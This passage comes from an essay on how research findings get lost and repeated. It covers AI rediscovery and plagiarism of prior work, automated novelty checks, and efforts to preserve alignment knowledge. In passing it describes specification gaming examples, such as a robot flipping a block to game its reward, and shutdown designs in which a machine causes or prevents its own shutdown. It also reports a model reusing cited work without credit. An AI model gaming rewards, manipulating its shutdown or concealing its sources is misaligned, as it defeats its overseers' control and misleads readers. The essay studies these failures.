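| Sets containing a line segment in every direction (the Kakeya problem) | Rios and Sawyer | Not reported |
| Serre's positivity conjecture in algebra | Suslin and Voevodsky | Not reported |

Xie chose families with prominent problems, so the rate of six out of 38 does not apply to the whole release. The comparisons came from AI readings, some of which relied on the model's existing knowledge instead of a fresh search. They may have missed some earlier work, and a specialist might reject some of the matches.

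The Vlasov–Maxwell manuscript combines old and new ideas in one proof. It proves that a cloud of charged particles that starts out smooth stays smooth. The main difficulty is ruling out that a particle's momentum grows without limit in a finite time. The proof bounds the total change in momentum over a short interval, instead of the force at each instant, so momentum needs at least *c*/*n* units of time to double from 2ⁿ, where *c* is a constant. Since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. Cheverry and Ibrahim had already used accumulated momentum changes in 2025, but Xie classes the doubling argument as new.

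### Lost attribution

The summary of the model's reasoning cites Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the paper never mentions them. The model therefore had access to their work, so this is lost attribution rather than independent discovery. The inventors of causal scrubbing similarly forgot to cite Geiger, whose work they knew well. The model might still have had the idea first and found Cheverry and Ibrahim's 2025 paper while checking it, but the summary shows that it was aware of earlier work.

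Outsiders can't make this check for most of the release, because only ten of the proofs come with prompts and reasoning summaries (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a procedure for correcting citations and promised better citations in future releases.

Credit can also get lost when people write up a model's results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, says that humans prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that found the arguments. Howlett, in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reported mathematicians' complaints that two of the ten results used recent ideas without proper citation. One result improved the limit on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space. Steven Miller said that a central argument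 came from a 2016 paper he co-wrote. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, wrote that OpenAI "seriously underperforms" at citation.

The other result showed that some groups (systems of elements that combine by fixed rules) lack a property called soficity. Its key step combined ideas from two papers that Andreas Thom co-wrote, published in 2016 and 2019. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Another group theorist, Francesco Fournier-Facio, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and blamed the publicity. In its announcement, OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. The company later changed the wording.

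The proofs can be correct even if their ideas are not new, just as Mary Tai's rediscovered formula for the area under a curve was correct. OpenAI provided a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, for each of the August results, and Leech and colleagues report complete certificates for 42% of the October ones. A certificate shows that the conclusion follows, but not who first thought of the steps.

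### What thirteen experts found

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-generated research documents. Thirty-six were proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated for the study with a published system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three on each of 12 topics in natural language processing. The other 14 were examples that the creators of two AI research systems had chosen to showcase, including ten papers by Sakana AI's AI Scientist.

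The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and checked those scores by emailing the earlier papers' authors.

The source papers' authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The total rises to 18, or 36%, if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors. Gupta and Pruthi's table implies that the experts originally flagged 24 documents and that the authors' replies brought six of them below the cutoff. Since a third of the accusations that the authors checked failed, the 36% is probably too high. The confirmed cases included five of the 14 showcase documents.

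One showcase proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper on measuring how confident a language model is. The proposal renamed the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Such renaming evidently makes copied ideas look new to people. In an earlier study by the makers of the proposal generator, experts had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones, but nobody had asked them to look for copying.

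The instruction to presume plagiarism may have made Gupta and Pruthi's experts too suspicious. The authors who confirmed the matches also had an interest in claiming credit. Most importantly, nobody examined human proposals in the same way, so the 24% figure doesn't show that AI systems repeat earlier work more often than people do. The figure also doesn't distinguish copying from reinvention, although the generator begins by retrieving papers on its topic and could easily have found the originals that way.

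### Automated novelty checks

Many AI research systems check their own ideas against the literature. The AI Scientist sends keyword searches to the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, reads up to ten results at a time for up to ten rounds, and labels an idea novel if it finds no clear match. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the system with GPT-4o on energy-efficient recommender systems. It labelled all 12 ideas novel, ten of its own and two that the researchers supplied.

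Several of the ideas were already known, such as micro-batching, the processing of training examples in small groups. One of the supplied ideas, e-fold cross-validation, had appeared under that exact name in recent papers listed on Semantic Scholar, but the AI Scientist's manuscript on the subject didn't cite them. Because the name was the same, a difference in vocabulary can't explain the omission. However, the test covered only one research topic, and in earlier trials the system had occasionally recognised an idea as old.

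Gupta and Pruthi separately tested two parts of a novelty check: finding an idea's source and recognising the match. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o received a proposal together with its source, each recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, the figures fell to 51% and 69%. The main difficulty was therefore finding the source. On a smaller set of 36 disguised papers, the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin and OpenScholar, a literature search system, detected none.

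Both studies used models that are now old. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several novelty checks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* They disguised each of 95 recent papers in four ways, making 380 proposals, and gave each check a list of up to 20 papers that included the original. They then removed the original, so the check should have accepted the proposal as new. They also tested the checks on 400 AI-generated ideas that were new relative to the earlier papers and were later published, at least in part, by researchers.

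| Check | Copies caught, out of 380 | Still rejected without the original | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| The generator Gupta and Pruthi used | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own check | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The third check caught every copy because it rejected almost everything. The first AI Scientist had let all of Beel's ideas through, but here it rejected more than half of the good ones. ClaimNov avoids this by splitting a proposal into separate claims and comparing each with claims from earlier papers, so it doesn't reject a whole proposal because one component is old.

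False alarms matter because most proposals may be original. Suppose 24 out of 100 proposals are copies, as in Gupta and Pruthi's sample. At the rates in the table, the first AI Scientist would reject all 24 copies and 39 of the 76 original proposals. ClaimNov would reject 23 of the copies and one original proposal.

These results are better than a real search would give, because each list contained the original and at most 19 other papers. Sonnet 4.6 also judged disguises that it had written itself. Liu and colleagues used 160 papers whose contribution, according to conference reviewers, was already present in an earlier paper. They hid that earlier paper among 19 others. ClaimNov ranked it first 21% of the time, and a simple measure of text similarity did so 37% of the time. Some of the reviewers may have been wrong, but finding the paper they had in mind was much harder than spotting a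 reworded copy.

### Swanson's fish oil

People were using searches to recover neglected knowledge long before language models. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared about 2,000 articles on Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold, with about 1,000 on fish oil in the diet. The two literatures seemed to have almost nothing to do with each other, but they shared some intermediate topics:

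- Articles on Raynaud's syndrome discussed thick blood, clumping platelets and the reactions of blood vessels.
- Articles on fish oil discussed its effects on the same three things.

Swanson concluded from reading alone that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, which nobody had proposed before. In a later letter, Swanson reported that researchers in Albany had tested the idea in a small controlled trial of 32 patients. They found that fish oil might improve tolerance of cold and delay the narrowing of blood vessels.

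Swanson's method links A to C through a shared B when no article mentions A and C together. This is difficult because there are so many possible links. Pairing each of 2,000 articles with each of 1,000 others gives two million pairs. *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues, 2013) recovered the fish-oil link semi-automatically by extracting statements from articles and connecting them in a network. But the researchers knew which link they were looking for, and it is harder to pick out a good link without knowing it beforehand.

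Language models now also connect problems to theorems from distant fields. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how a model got researchers past an obstacle in computational geometry by retrieving the Kirszbraun extension theorem from a distant field. Xie found the same kind of borrowing throughout OpenAI's October release. For instance, one proof about an infinite group relied on a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points. Such borrowing is useful as long as the paper names the theorem.

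### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many problems scattered across his papers. Thomas Bloom's website lists them and marks each as open or solved. At the end of October 2025 it listed 685 of 1,105 as open, but in practice "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched online for a solution without finding one.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes how the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to search for solutions to every problem with that label. It found published solutions to ten and notable partial results on ten more. The researchers saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress. Several coauthors work at OpenAI, but anyone can check the references.

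The solutions had been hard to find for different reasons. Problem 339 came from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations. The answer to problem 1043 was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

Problem 515 is the best example of related work obscured by different terminology. Erdős asked about integrals of |*f*|^(−λ) for certain functions *f*. A 1984 paper had studied integrals of *e*^(−*F*) for a broader class of functions *F*, without mentioning Erdős or the problem. Setting *F* = λ log |*f*| turns *e*^(−*F*) into |*f*|^(−λ), but a keyword search would have little chance of finding that connection.

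In a social media post he later deleted, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced the finds as solutions to "previously unsolved" problems. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. That criticism seems unfair, since Sawhney and Sellke had asked the model to search for existing solutions. Weil's post had described the results of a successful literature search as discoveries.

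Models have since also solved some of the problems themselves, and some of those solutions turned out to repeat earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a public record of AI work on the list. With little human help, AI systems solved or made progress on 57 problems for which nobody had found comparable literature. For another 24, people found comparable literature afterwards. If the two groups don't overlap, comparable literature was found for 24 of 81 problems, or about 30%. That share could rise as people find more old papers.

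The 30% isn't comparable to the 2% to 3% of scientific projects that someone else duplicates at about the same time, because it includes solutions from any earlier date and the list contained problems wrongly marked as open. For example, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397, one of several for which models produced proofs, had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese test for selecting an Olympiad team.

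*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems AI solved until the website made them popular, and that small changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. It names three clear exceptions, including the unit distance conjecture. Even there, a mathematician named Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that very similar ideas in the literature had gone uncredited.

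### How much a search misses

Recall is the share of existing answers that a search finds. GPT-5's recall on the Erdős problems is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 685 problems had published solutions. It found ten, which would be half of them if there were 20 but only a tenth if there were 100. A screening of 700 supposedly open Erdős problems, described in *From Solvers to Research*, has the same limitation. It addressed 13 problems, eight of which already had published solutions.

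Researchers can measure recall only in cases where they already know the answer. The two Semantic Scholar results of 51% and 69% come from such a test, but it used older models. The rankings by Liu and colleagues are newer but used short fixed lists, so they provide little evidence about searching the whole literature.

Recall also determines how strongly a failed search suggests that no solution has been published. Mathematicians, including Terence Tao, have begun to post unsuccessful AI searches on the Erdős website, which Bubeck and colleagues call a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. Suppose that 10% of the problems listed as open have published solutions, and that a search never reports a false one. With a recall of 70%, a failed search reduces the chance that a published solution exists from 10% to about 3%. With a recall of 20%, the chance only falls to about 8%. Anyone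 who uses AI search to help preserve alignment findings would need at least a rough estimate of its recall.

Even careful people can miss answers that are already published. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, removed one problem from an earlier version after a review found the answer in the literature.

### When a model's result is independent

A model's result is hard to call independent when the model's training text may contain the original. Bubeck and colleagues include an account by Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 how many checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs for a network of *n* points. After several wrong arguments, GPT-5 gave an elegant proof that the number is at least *n*/2, rounded down. Guruswami and Gopalan then found, without the model's help, a construction that needs exactly that many.

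The researchers soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's proof was identical to Alon's, but their own construction was different. They therefore appear to have rediscovered half of the result, while the model probably reproduced the other half from its training data. When they asked GPT-5 Pro the question again from scratch, it named Alon's paper.

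Better evidence comes from testing AI systems on work too recent to be in their training data. Sébastien Bubeck did this with a paper on how large the steps of gradient descent can be if each step must reduce the loss by no more than the step before. The first version of the paper proved that steps up to 1/*L* are safe, where *L* measures how quickly the slope can change, and that steps above 1.75/*L* are not. The second version proved that all steps up to 1.75/*L* are safe.

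Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version of the paper and asked for an improvement. The model proved that steps up to 1.5/*L* are safe. Bubeck found no web search in the model's reasoning, and its proof was quite different from the second version's. The weaker result is also some evidence of independence, because a model copying the second version would presumably have given 1.75/*L*. This is one example, and Bubeck is an OpenAI employee, but it was the first paper he tried, so he didn't pick it as the best of many attempts.

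Another approach uses problems whose answers aren't public. Anthropic (2026) describes First Proof, a set of research problems that some mathematicians have solved but told few others about. This works only if the answers stay private. In September 2026, when OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported a dispute over unpublished work by outside mathematicians. The dispute raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. If unpublished work can reach a model through its users, we can't conclude that a result was new to the model just because nobody had published it.

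## Ways to preserve alignment findings

Alignment researchers have tried to keep track of what they know with catalogues, a dataset, newsletters, annual reviews, wikis and, since October 2026, a journal. Nobody has measured whether any of these stops people from repeating old work. Medical researchers have measured how often new studies ignore earlier ones, and their experience suggests that a good summary of past work doesn't help much unless people change their plans after reading it.

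### Krakovna's catalogue

Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples is a shared spreadsheet with a form for suggesting new entries. Krakovna merged several shorter lists, put the examples in a standard format and left out behaviour that was merely surprising. The list had 30 entries in April 2018, and readers soon contributed 20 more. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, an article on DeepMind's website, put the total at around 60. In one example, a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it flipped the red block over instead because its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face.

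The catalogue took Krakovna only about ten hours to create and maintain in its early years, because other people had found and summarised most of the examples. Readers mainly reported using it to persuade people. One had previously had to make up examples in conversation, unsure whether anything like them had happened. Krakovna noticed that people who hear a single example tend to suggest a way to close that loophole, a response that is less convincing as a general answer when there are 50 examples.

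This is good evidence that people use the catalogue, but not that it prevents repeated mistakes. A list of incidents also leaves readers to work out the causes and fixes. The 2020 article gives some of them. For instance, it explains that the boat-racing program went in circles because its bonuses were not potential-based, which connects the case to Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem.

### Pages that move

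DeepMind's article on specification gaming moved to a different address, despite reports that it had vanished. Longterm Wiki's *DeepMind's specification gaming research* records that an older address led to a "Page not found" message on 15 March 2026. The article was still on DeepMind's site in July. The wiki page also lists the server's response as 200, the code for a successful request. If that is accurate, an automatic link checker that looked only at the code would have counted the dead page as working.

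A second copy of *Specification gaming* already existed on LessWrong. A commenter there explained that they had asked Krakovna to post it on the site because people would link to it more often.

The spreadsheet is at greater risk than the article. People often reach it through a shortened link, which could break even if the spreadsheet stayed where it was. Somebody has put a 74-line backup online under the title *Specification Gaming Examples*. The backup preserves the entries it contains, but a reader who finds only the backup can't tell what Krakovna has added since.

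### A snapshot of the literature

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected the texts of alignment research into a dataset. It includes 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 707 arXiv papers, 420 newsletter summaries and 582 wiki entries, along with blogs, books and interview transcripts. With the less relevant texts they added for comparison, the dataset contains more than 53 million words. They criticized earlier catalogues for leaving out important sources, falling out of date and being hard for software to read.

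In Kirchner and colleagues' dataset, the number of arXiv papers on alignment seemed to drop sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that papers were missing because they had built the dataset by hand from a collection made in 2020. They trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite. Given one of each, it ranks the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. They ran it on arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above their cutoff, more than six times the number they had started with. The apparent decline disappeared, but a classifier this imprecise probably let in many papers on other subjects.

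The dataset is a good place to search, but it doesn't link documents that contain the same idea. The 2022 paper describes a snapshot and gives no schedule for updating it.

### Newsletters and annual reviews

Most of the newsletter summaries available to Kirchner and colleagues came from one person, Rohin Shah, who ran the *Alignment Newsletter*. A 2026 comment in *Q Home's Shortform* (Q Home, 2022), a running thread on LessWrong, refers to the newsletter in the past tense and proposes that the forum pay people to discuss alignment ideas. The old summaries are still useful, but they don't cover recent work.

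The most thorough current overview is the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in an annual series. It sorts about 800 links by research agenda and includes standing criticisms of each agenda where the reviewers could find them, though they spent only about two hours on each entry. They also try to record what didn't work out, and Shallow Review's *Methodology* describes a "Graveyard" for agendas known to be inactive. The Graveyard is the closest thing the field has to a public list of abandoned approaches. But a newcomer would also need to know whether an agenda became inactive because somebody proved that it couldn't work, because the money ran out or because its only researcher changed jobs.

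The review also shows how errors can enter such a record. A reader from AE Studio, a company whose work it covers, reported that three of the listed papers had correct links but invented titles, and that a supposed critique linked to a placeholder address. The reader suspected that a language model was responsible. The reviewers replied that they had written the review themselves, with limited, documented use of language models. They had also asked 50 specialists to check it.

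The reviewers also found that the software they used to collect and sort more than 3,000 links had systematically missed things, so they went through the links again by hand. Shallow Review warns readers not to treat a paper's absence as strong evidence that it is irrelevant. It estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would double it in under four years. The reviewers expect the job to become too big to do by hand and are considering a continuously updated version.

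People also keep writing new overviews of the field. The methodology page lists 18 other reviews and taxonomies. When a Berkeley researcher posted a *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a commenter replied that their team had done something similar the year before. Several overviews can be useful if they serve different readers, but somebody has to keep each one current.

### Wikis, concept maps and rereading

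Wikis should be easier to maintain because anyone who spots an error can fix it, though there is no guarantee that anyone will. The dataset from 2022 drew on three wikis: LessWrong's concept pages, Stampy, which answers questions about AI safety, and Arbital, which had published long explanations of alignment ideas. Arbital had been largely abandoned, but LessWrong preserved its explanations by importing its pages in 2025.

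Holtman's 2021 survey of corrigibility is a concept map that separates the ideas sharing that name, such as accepting shutdown and helping people work out what they want. Holtman reworded its account of the term's origin after readers commented on it. But the survey is a forum post and doesn't cover proposals published since 2021, including Thornley's, Nayebi's and Hudson's.

A simpler method is to reread old work in public. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) revisited an influential post by Paul Christiano on its tenth anniversary and remarked that people had adopted its approach but forgotten the original arguments. That is one reader's impression. Anniversary posts also tend to favour work that is already famous.

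### A journal for alignment

The founders of the Alignment Forum said that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum offered faster and more comprehensive peer review. In 2026 another group decided that the field needed a journal. *An alignment journal features and policies* argues that forum feedback is very uneven and that only the most popular posts reliably get close expert attention. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions.

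Several of its policies bear directly on preservation:

- Each article gets a DOI, a permanent identifier that forwards readers to the article's current address.
- Each accepted paper comes with a "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer describes its strengths, weaknesses and relationship to earlier work.
- The journal wants negative results, including refutations and attempts at formalization "that failed for an articulable reason".
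- It accepts papers that bring existing work together, even if they contain no new result.

The policy on negative results is the most valuable of these, because researchers otherwise have little reason to write up an approach that failed. The Alignment Journal's website lists "Superalignment Anti-Literature Review" among the first papers under review. It covers the limitations of 23 ways to control a superintelligent AI, including a shutdown button, the assistance game and interpretability.

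The journal will leave many findings unpreserved. *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* rules out benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and interpretability results that report findings in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. Submissions must normally be on a preprint server first. Most forum posts would probably not qualify, and neither would Krakovna's catalogue, although Krakovna is on the advisory board.

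The journal's plan to pay reviewers has had a small trial. For the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. The payments came to about $850 per paper. Authors and reviewers had very little conflict over the abstracts, though the organisers had worried that they would. The trial didn't test whether the abstracts mentioned precedents that the authors had missed. The journal may spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, and its main donor has funded its first year.

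### What medicine has measured

Clinical trials are easier to compare than alignment papers, because many of them test the same treatment and report the same outcome. Meta-analyses pool the results of several trials on one question. In *A Systematic Examination of the Citation of Prior Research in Reports of Randomized, Controlled Trials* (2011), Karen Robinson and Steven Goodman used 227 meta-analyses to check whether each of the 1,523 trials in them had cited the earlier trials on the same question.

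The median trial cited 21% of the earlier trials it could have cited. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five earlier trials to cite, 46% cited one or none. The median number cited was two, and it didn't rise as the number of earlier trials grew, so trials tended to miss a larger share of the literature as it grew. Two citations cover 40% of the evidence when there are five earlier trials, but only 10% when there are 20.

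Missing citations don't prove that the researchers were unaware of the earlier trials. The people who compiled the meta-analyses also had hindsight, and may have grouped trials that the original researchers considered quite different. But the gap is too large for these explanations to fully account for it, and a study of one drug shows the possible consequences.

Aprotinin reduces bleeding during heart surgery. Dean Fergusson and colleagues, in *Randomized Controlled Trials of Aprotinin in Cardiac Surgery* (2005), found 64 trials published between 1987 and 2002. They pooled the trials in order of publication and recalculated the drug's effect after each one. The estimate had stabilized by the twelfth trial, in June 1992, and showed that aprotinin cut the odds of needing a blood transfusion by about three-quarters. Researchers published 52 more trials over the next ten years. Many patients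 in the comparison groups presumably received transfusions that the drug would have prevented.

The later researchers cited a median of 20% of the earlier trials. Only seven of 44 later reports mentioned the largest one, which had 1,784 patients.

By 1992 there was enough evidence to settle whether aprotinin reduces transfusions, but not whether it is safe. In 2008 Fergusson and colleagues reported a large trial that compared it with two cheaper drugs. The trial had stopped early because more patients on aprotinin were dying, about 6% against 4%, though European regulators later doubted its reliability. The dozens of small trials had not settled whether the drug was safe either. If researchers had known the earlier work better, they might have run fewer trials and asked a more useful question.

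Some medical journals and funders now expect researchers to show how a new study relates to a systematic review, which uses a stated method to search for all the relevant studies. *The Lancet* introduced such a requirement in 2005. There seems to be no controlled test of whether these rules reduce unnecessary trials.

The closest evidence comes from anaesthesia research and is discouraging. In 2000, a systematic review identified an effective way to prevent pain from injections of the anaesthetic propofol and recommended what to study next. *Ability of a Meta-analysis to Prevent Redundant Research* (Habre et al., 2014) found 136 later trials with almost 20,000 patients. Nearly three-quarters of the trials cited the review, but only a little over a third had a design that Habre and colleagues considered clinically relevant. Journals can require a citation much more easily than they can make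 researchers change a study they have already planned.

These figures can't be applied to alignment. Twelve proposals for corrigible machines can't be combined into a single estimate the way twelve trials of one drug can, because the proposals make different assumptions and pursue slightly different goals. The timing problem does apply, though. Checking for earlier work at publication can correct who gets credit, but by then the researchers have already spent the time.

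### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause of loss | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Lists of equivalent terms | Long established in medical databases, only proposed for alignment |
| Private dead ends | Public records of failed approaches | The Graveyard exists and the journal invites such papers, but nobody has tested the effect |
| Moved or deleted pages | Permanent identifiers and archived copies | Standard in academic publishing, uncommon for forum posts |
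| Thin citation | Statements of prior art | Some medical journals require them, with no proven effect on duplication |
| Abandoned resources | Paid maintainers | ODYSSEY tested payment for reviews, but nobody has tested payment for upkeep |

The main database of medical research has a controlled vocabulary, so someone who searches for "heart attack" also finds papers about "myocardial infarction". Alignment research has nothing comparable. A LessWrong user has proposed a platform where programs would suggest links between posts and people would confirm them, using labels such as "same as", "contradicts" and "part of". The labels would need conditions attached. For example, linear attention is the same as fast weights only without softmax and normalisation, and an unqualified "same as" between highway and residual networks would restart the argument over those two architectures.

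This remedy would take little effort to test. Researchers could describe some old results in plain words, without naming them, and compare how many newcomers can find with and without the list.

Records of failures are much more useful when they include the reason. For example, "we tried adding a fixed reward for shutdown" is much less informative without the explanation that the machine caused its own shutdown whenever its prospects got worse. Readers who know the reason can also tell when it no longer applies.

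A DOI would have solved the problem with DeepMind's article if somebody at DeepMind had updated the URL it pointed to. It wouldn't help if the company deleted the article, so a finding also needs a copy that someone else controls.

A useful statement of prior art would say where the authors searched, which terms they used, what the closest earlier work is and how their own work differs from it. Readers could then tell a failed search from no search and repeat the search with better terms. The journal's reviewer abstracts have an advantage over such a statement because reviewers have less reason than authors to play down a precedent.

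Upkeep need not take much time. The entries in the 2025 review would take about 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks, at two hours for each of about 70 agendas, though collecting the links and checking the drafts would add a lot to that. Upkeep is hard to sustain because donors and employers tend to reward new projects more than repeated updates to old ones. Paying a maintainer by the year gives them a reason to continue after the novelty has worn off.

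### An example entry

Utility indifference, in which designers compensate a machine for whatever it would lose by being shut down, is a good subject for a trial entry because it has a long history, several known faults and at least one apparent rediscovery.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Problem | How can designers stop a machine from caring whether people shut it down? |
| Idea | Give it back the value it expects to lose through the shutdown |
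| Other terms | Indifference methods, compensatory rewards, balancing terms |
| Not to be confused with | Utility indifference pricing, a method in finance |
| First known version | Armstrong, 2010 |
| Formal test | Five conditions in *Corrigibility*, by Soares and colleagues, released in 2014 and usually dated 2015 |
| Failure 1 | If the compensation is fixed, the machine may try to cause or prevent a shutdown when its prospects change |
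| Failure 2 | Even with exact compensation, the machine has no reason to repair its shutdown button or build helpers that obey it |
| Successors | Safe interruptibility (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) and Holtman's protected safety layer (2019) |
| Related later design | Hudson's corrigibility transformation (2026) |
| Disputed | Holtman claims to meet all five conditions. Nayebi (2025) writes that existing proposals meet them only partly |
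| Repeats | A forum commenter's version, later withdrawn. Nobody has established whether it was independent |

The first row is most likely to have helped the commenter, who was thinking about how to solve the shutdown problem and had no reason to search for "utility indifference". A search for that term alone would also have returned papers about pricing financial contracts.

The two failures would probably save more time than the dates, because a newcomer with a similar idea could test it against them in an afternoon. The row on the dispute leaves the question open, and it should stay open until someone compares the proofs. The entry would have needed revising in at least 2016, 2019, 2025 and 2026, so even a narrow topic needs someone to follow it for years.

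### Objections

Searching for earlier work takes time that researchers could spend on new research. Suppose a search takes one day and could avoid 60 days of repeated work. It saves at least as much time as it takes if it exposes at least one project in 60 as a repeat. If it catches only half of all repeats, at least one project in 30, or 3.3%, must be a repeat. Nobody knows the rate for alignment, and the 2% to 3% from other sciences mostly concerns work done at the same time, which a search often can't find because it isn't public yet. So it isn't obvious that every small project needs a full day's search. AI tools can make the search much quicker, although they miss some earlier work. A search can also turn up a known failure or a better method, which helps even when the project is new.

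Another objection is that deriving a result independently teaches people how to do research and sometimes produces something new. Guruswami and Gopalan reached the same answer about error-correcting codes as Noga Alon, but with a different construction. A second derivation can also expose a mistake in the first. The LessWrong user who proposed the linking platform adds that reading existing work first often made them lose interest before they had written anything, and could erase whatever was unusual in their original view.

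These are good reasons to think before searching, but not to skip the search. A researcher can spend a few days on a problem, write a dated draft, and then look for earlier work before committing months to the project. The draft would also be better evidence of independence than exists for most of the historical cases. If the result is not new, the researcher can still cite the original and publish the result as a check on it.

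Catalogues can also entrench a bad framing. Someone who files every failure under "specification gaming" may stop noticing that the failures need different fixes. The record so far is fairly reassuring. Krakovna used the collected examples to distinguish badly designed rewards from cases where a program interferes with how its reward is implemented. The annual review changed its main division in 2025, from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" and "white-box" methods, with further changes expected. The risk is greater for a catalogue that nobody revises as the field changes.

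The hardest objection is that people withhold some findings for safety. A detailed list of ways to defeat a safeguard would help attackers as well as researchers. Published stories about how AI systems behave also become training text and might encourage the same behaviour in models. The 2025 review lists a small research agenda on this possibility.

One compromise would be a confidential archive, where laboratories deposit dated accounts of what they tried and an independent custodian decides who may read them and when to release them. The Protein Data Bank's confidential deposits are a precedent. For alignment this is only an idea, and it would be harder to carry out because protein structures are rarely dangerous and their depositors usually want to publish them within a year or two.
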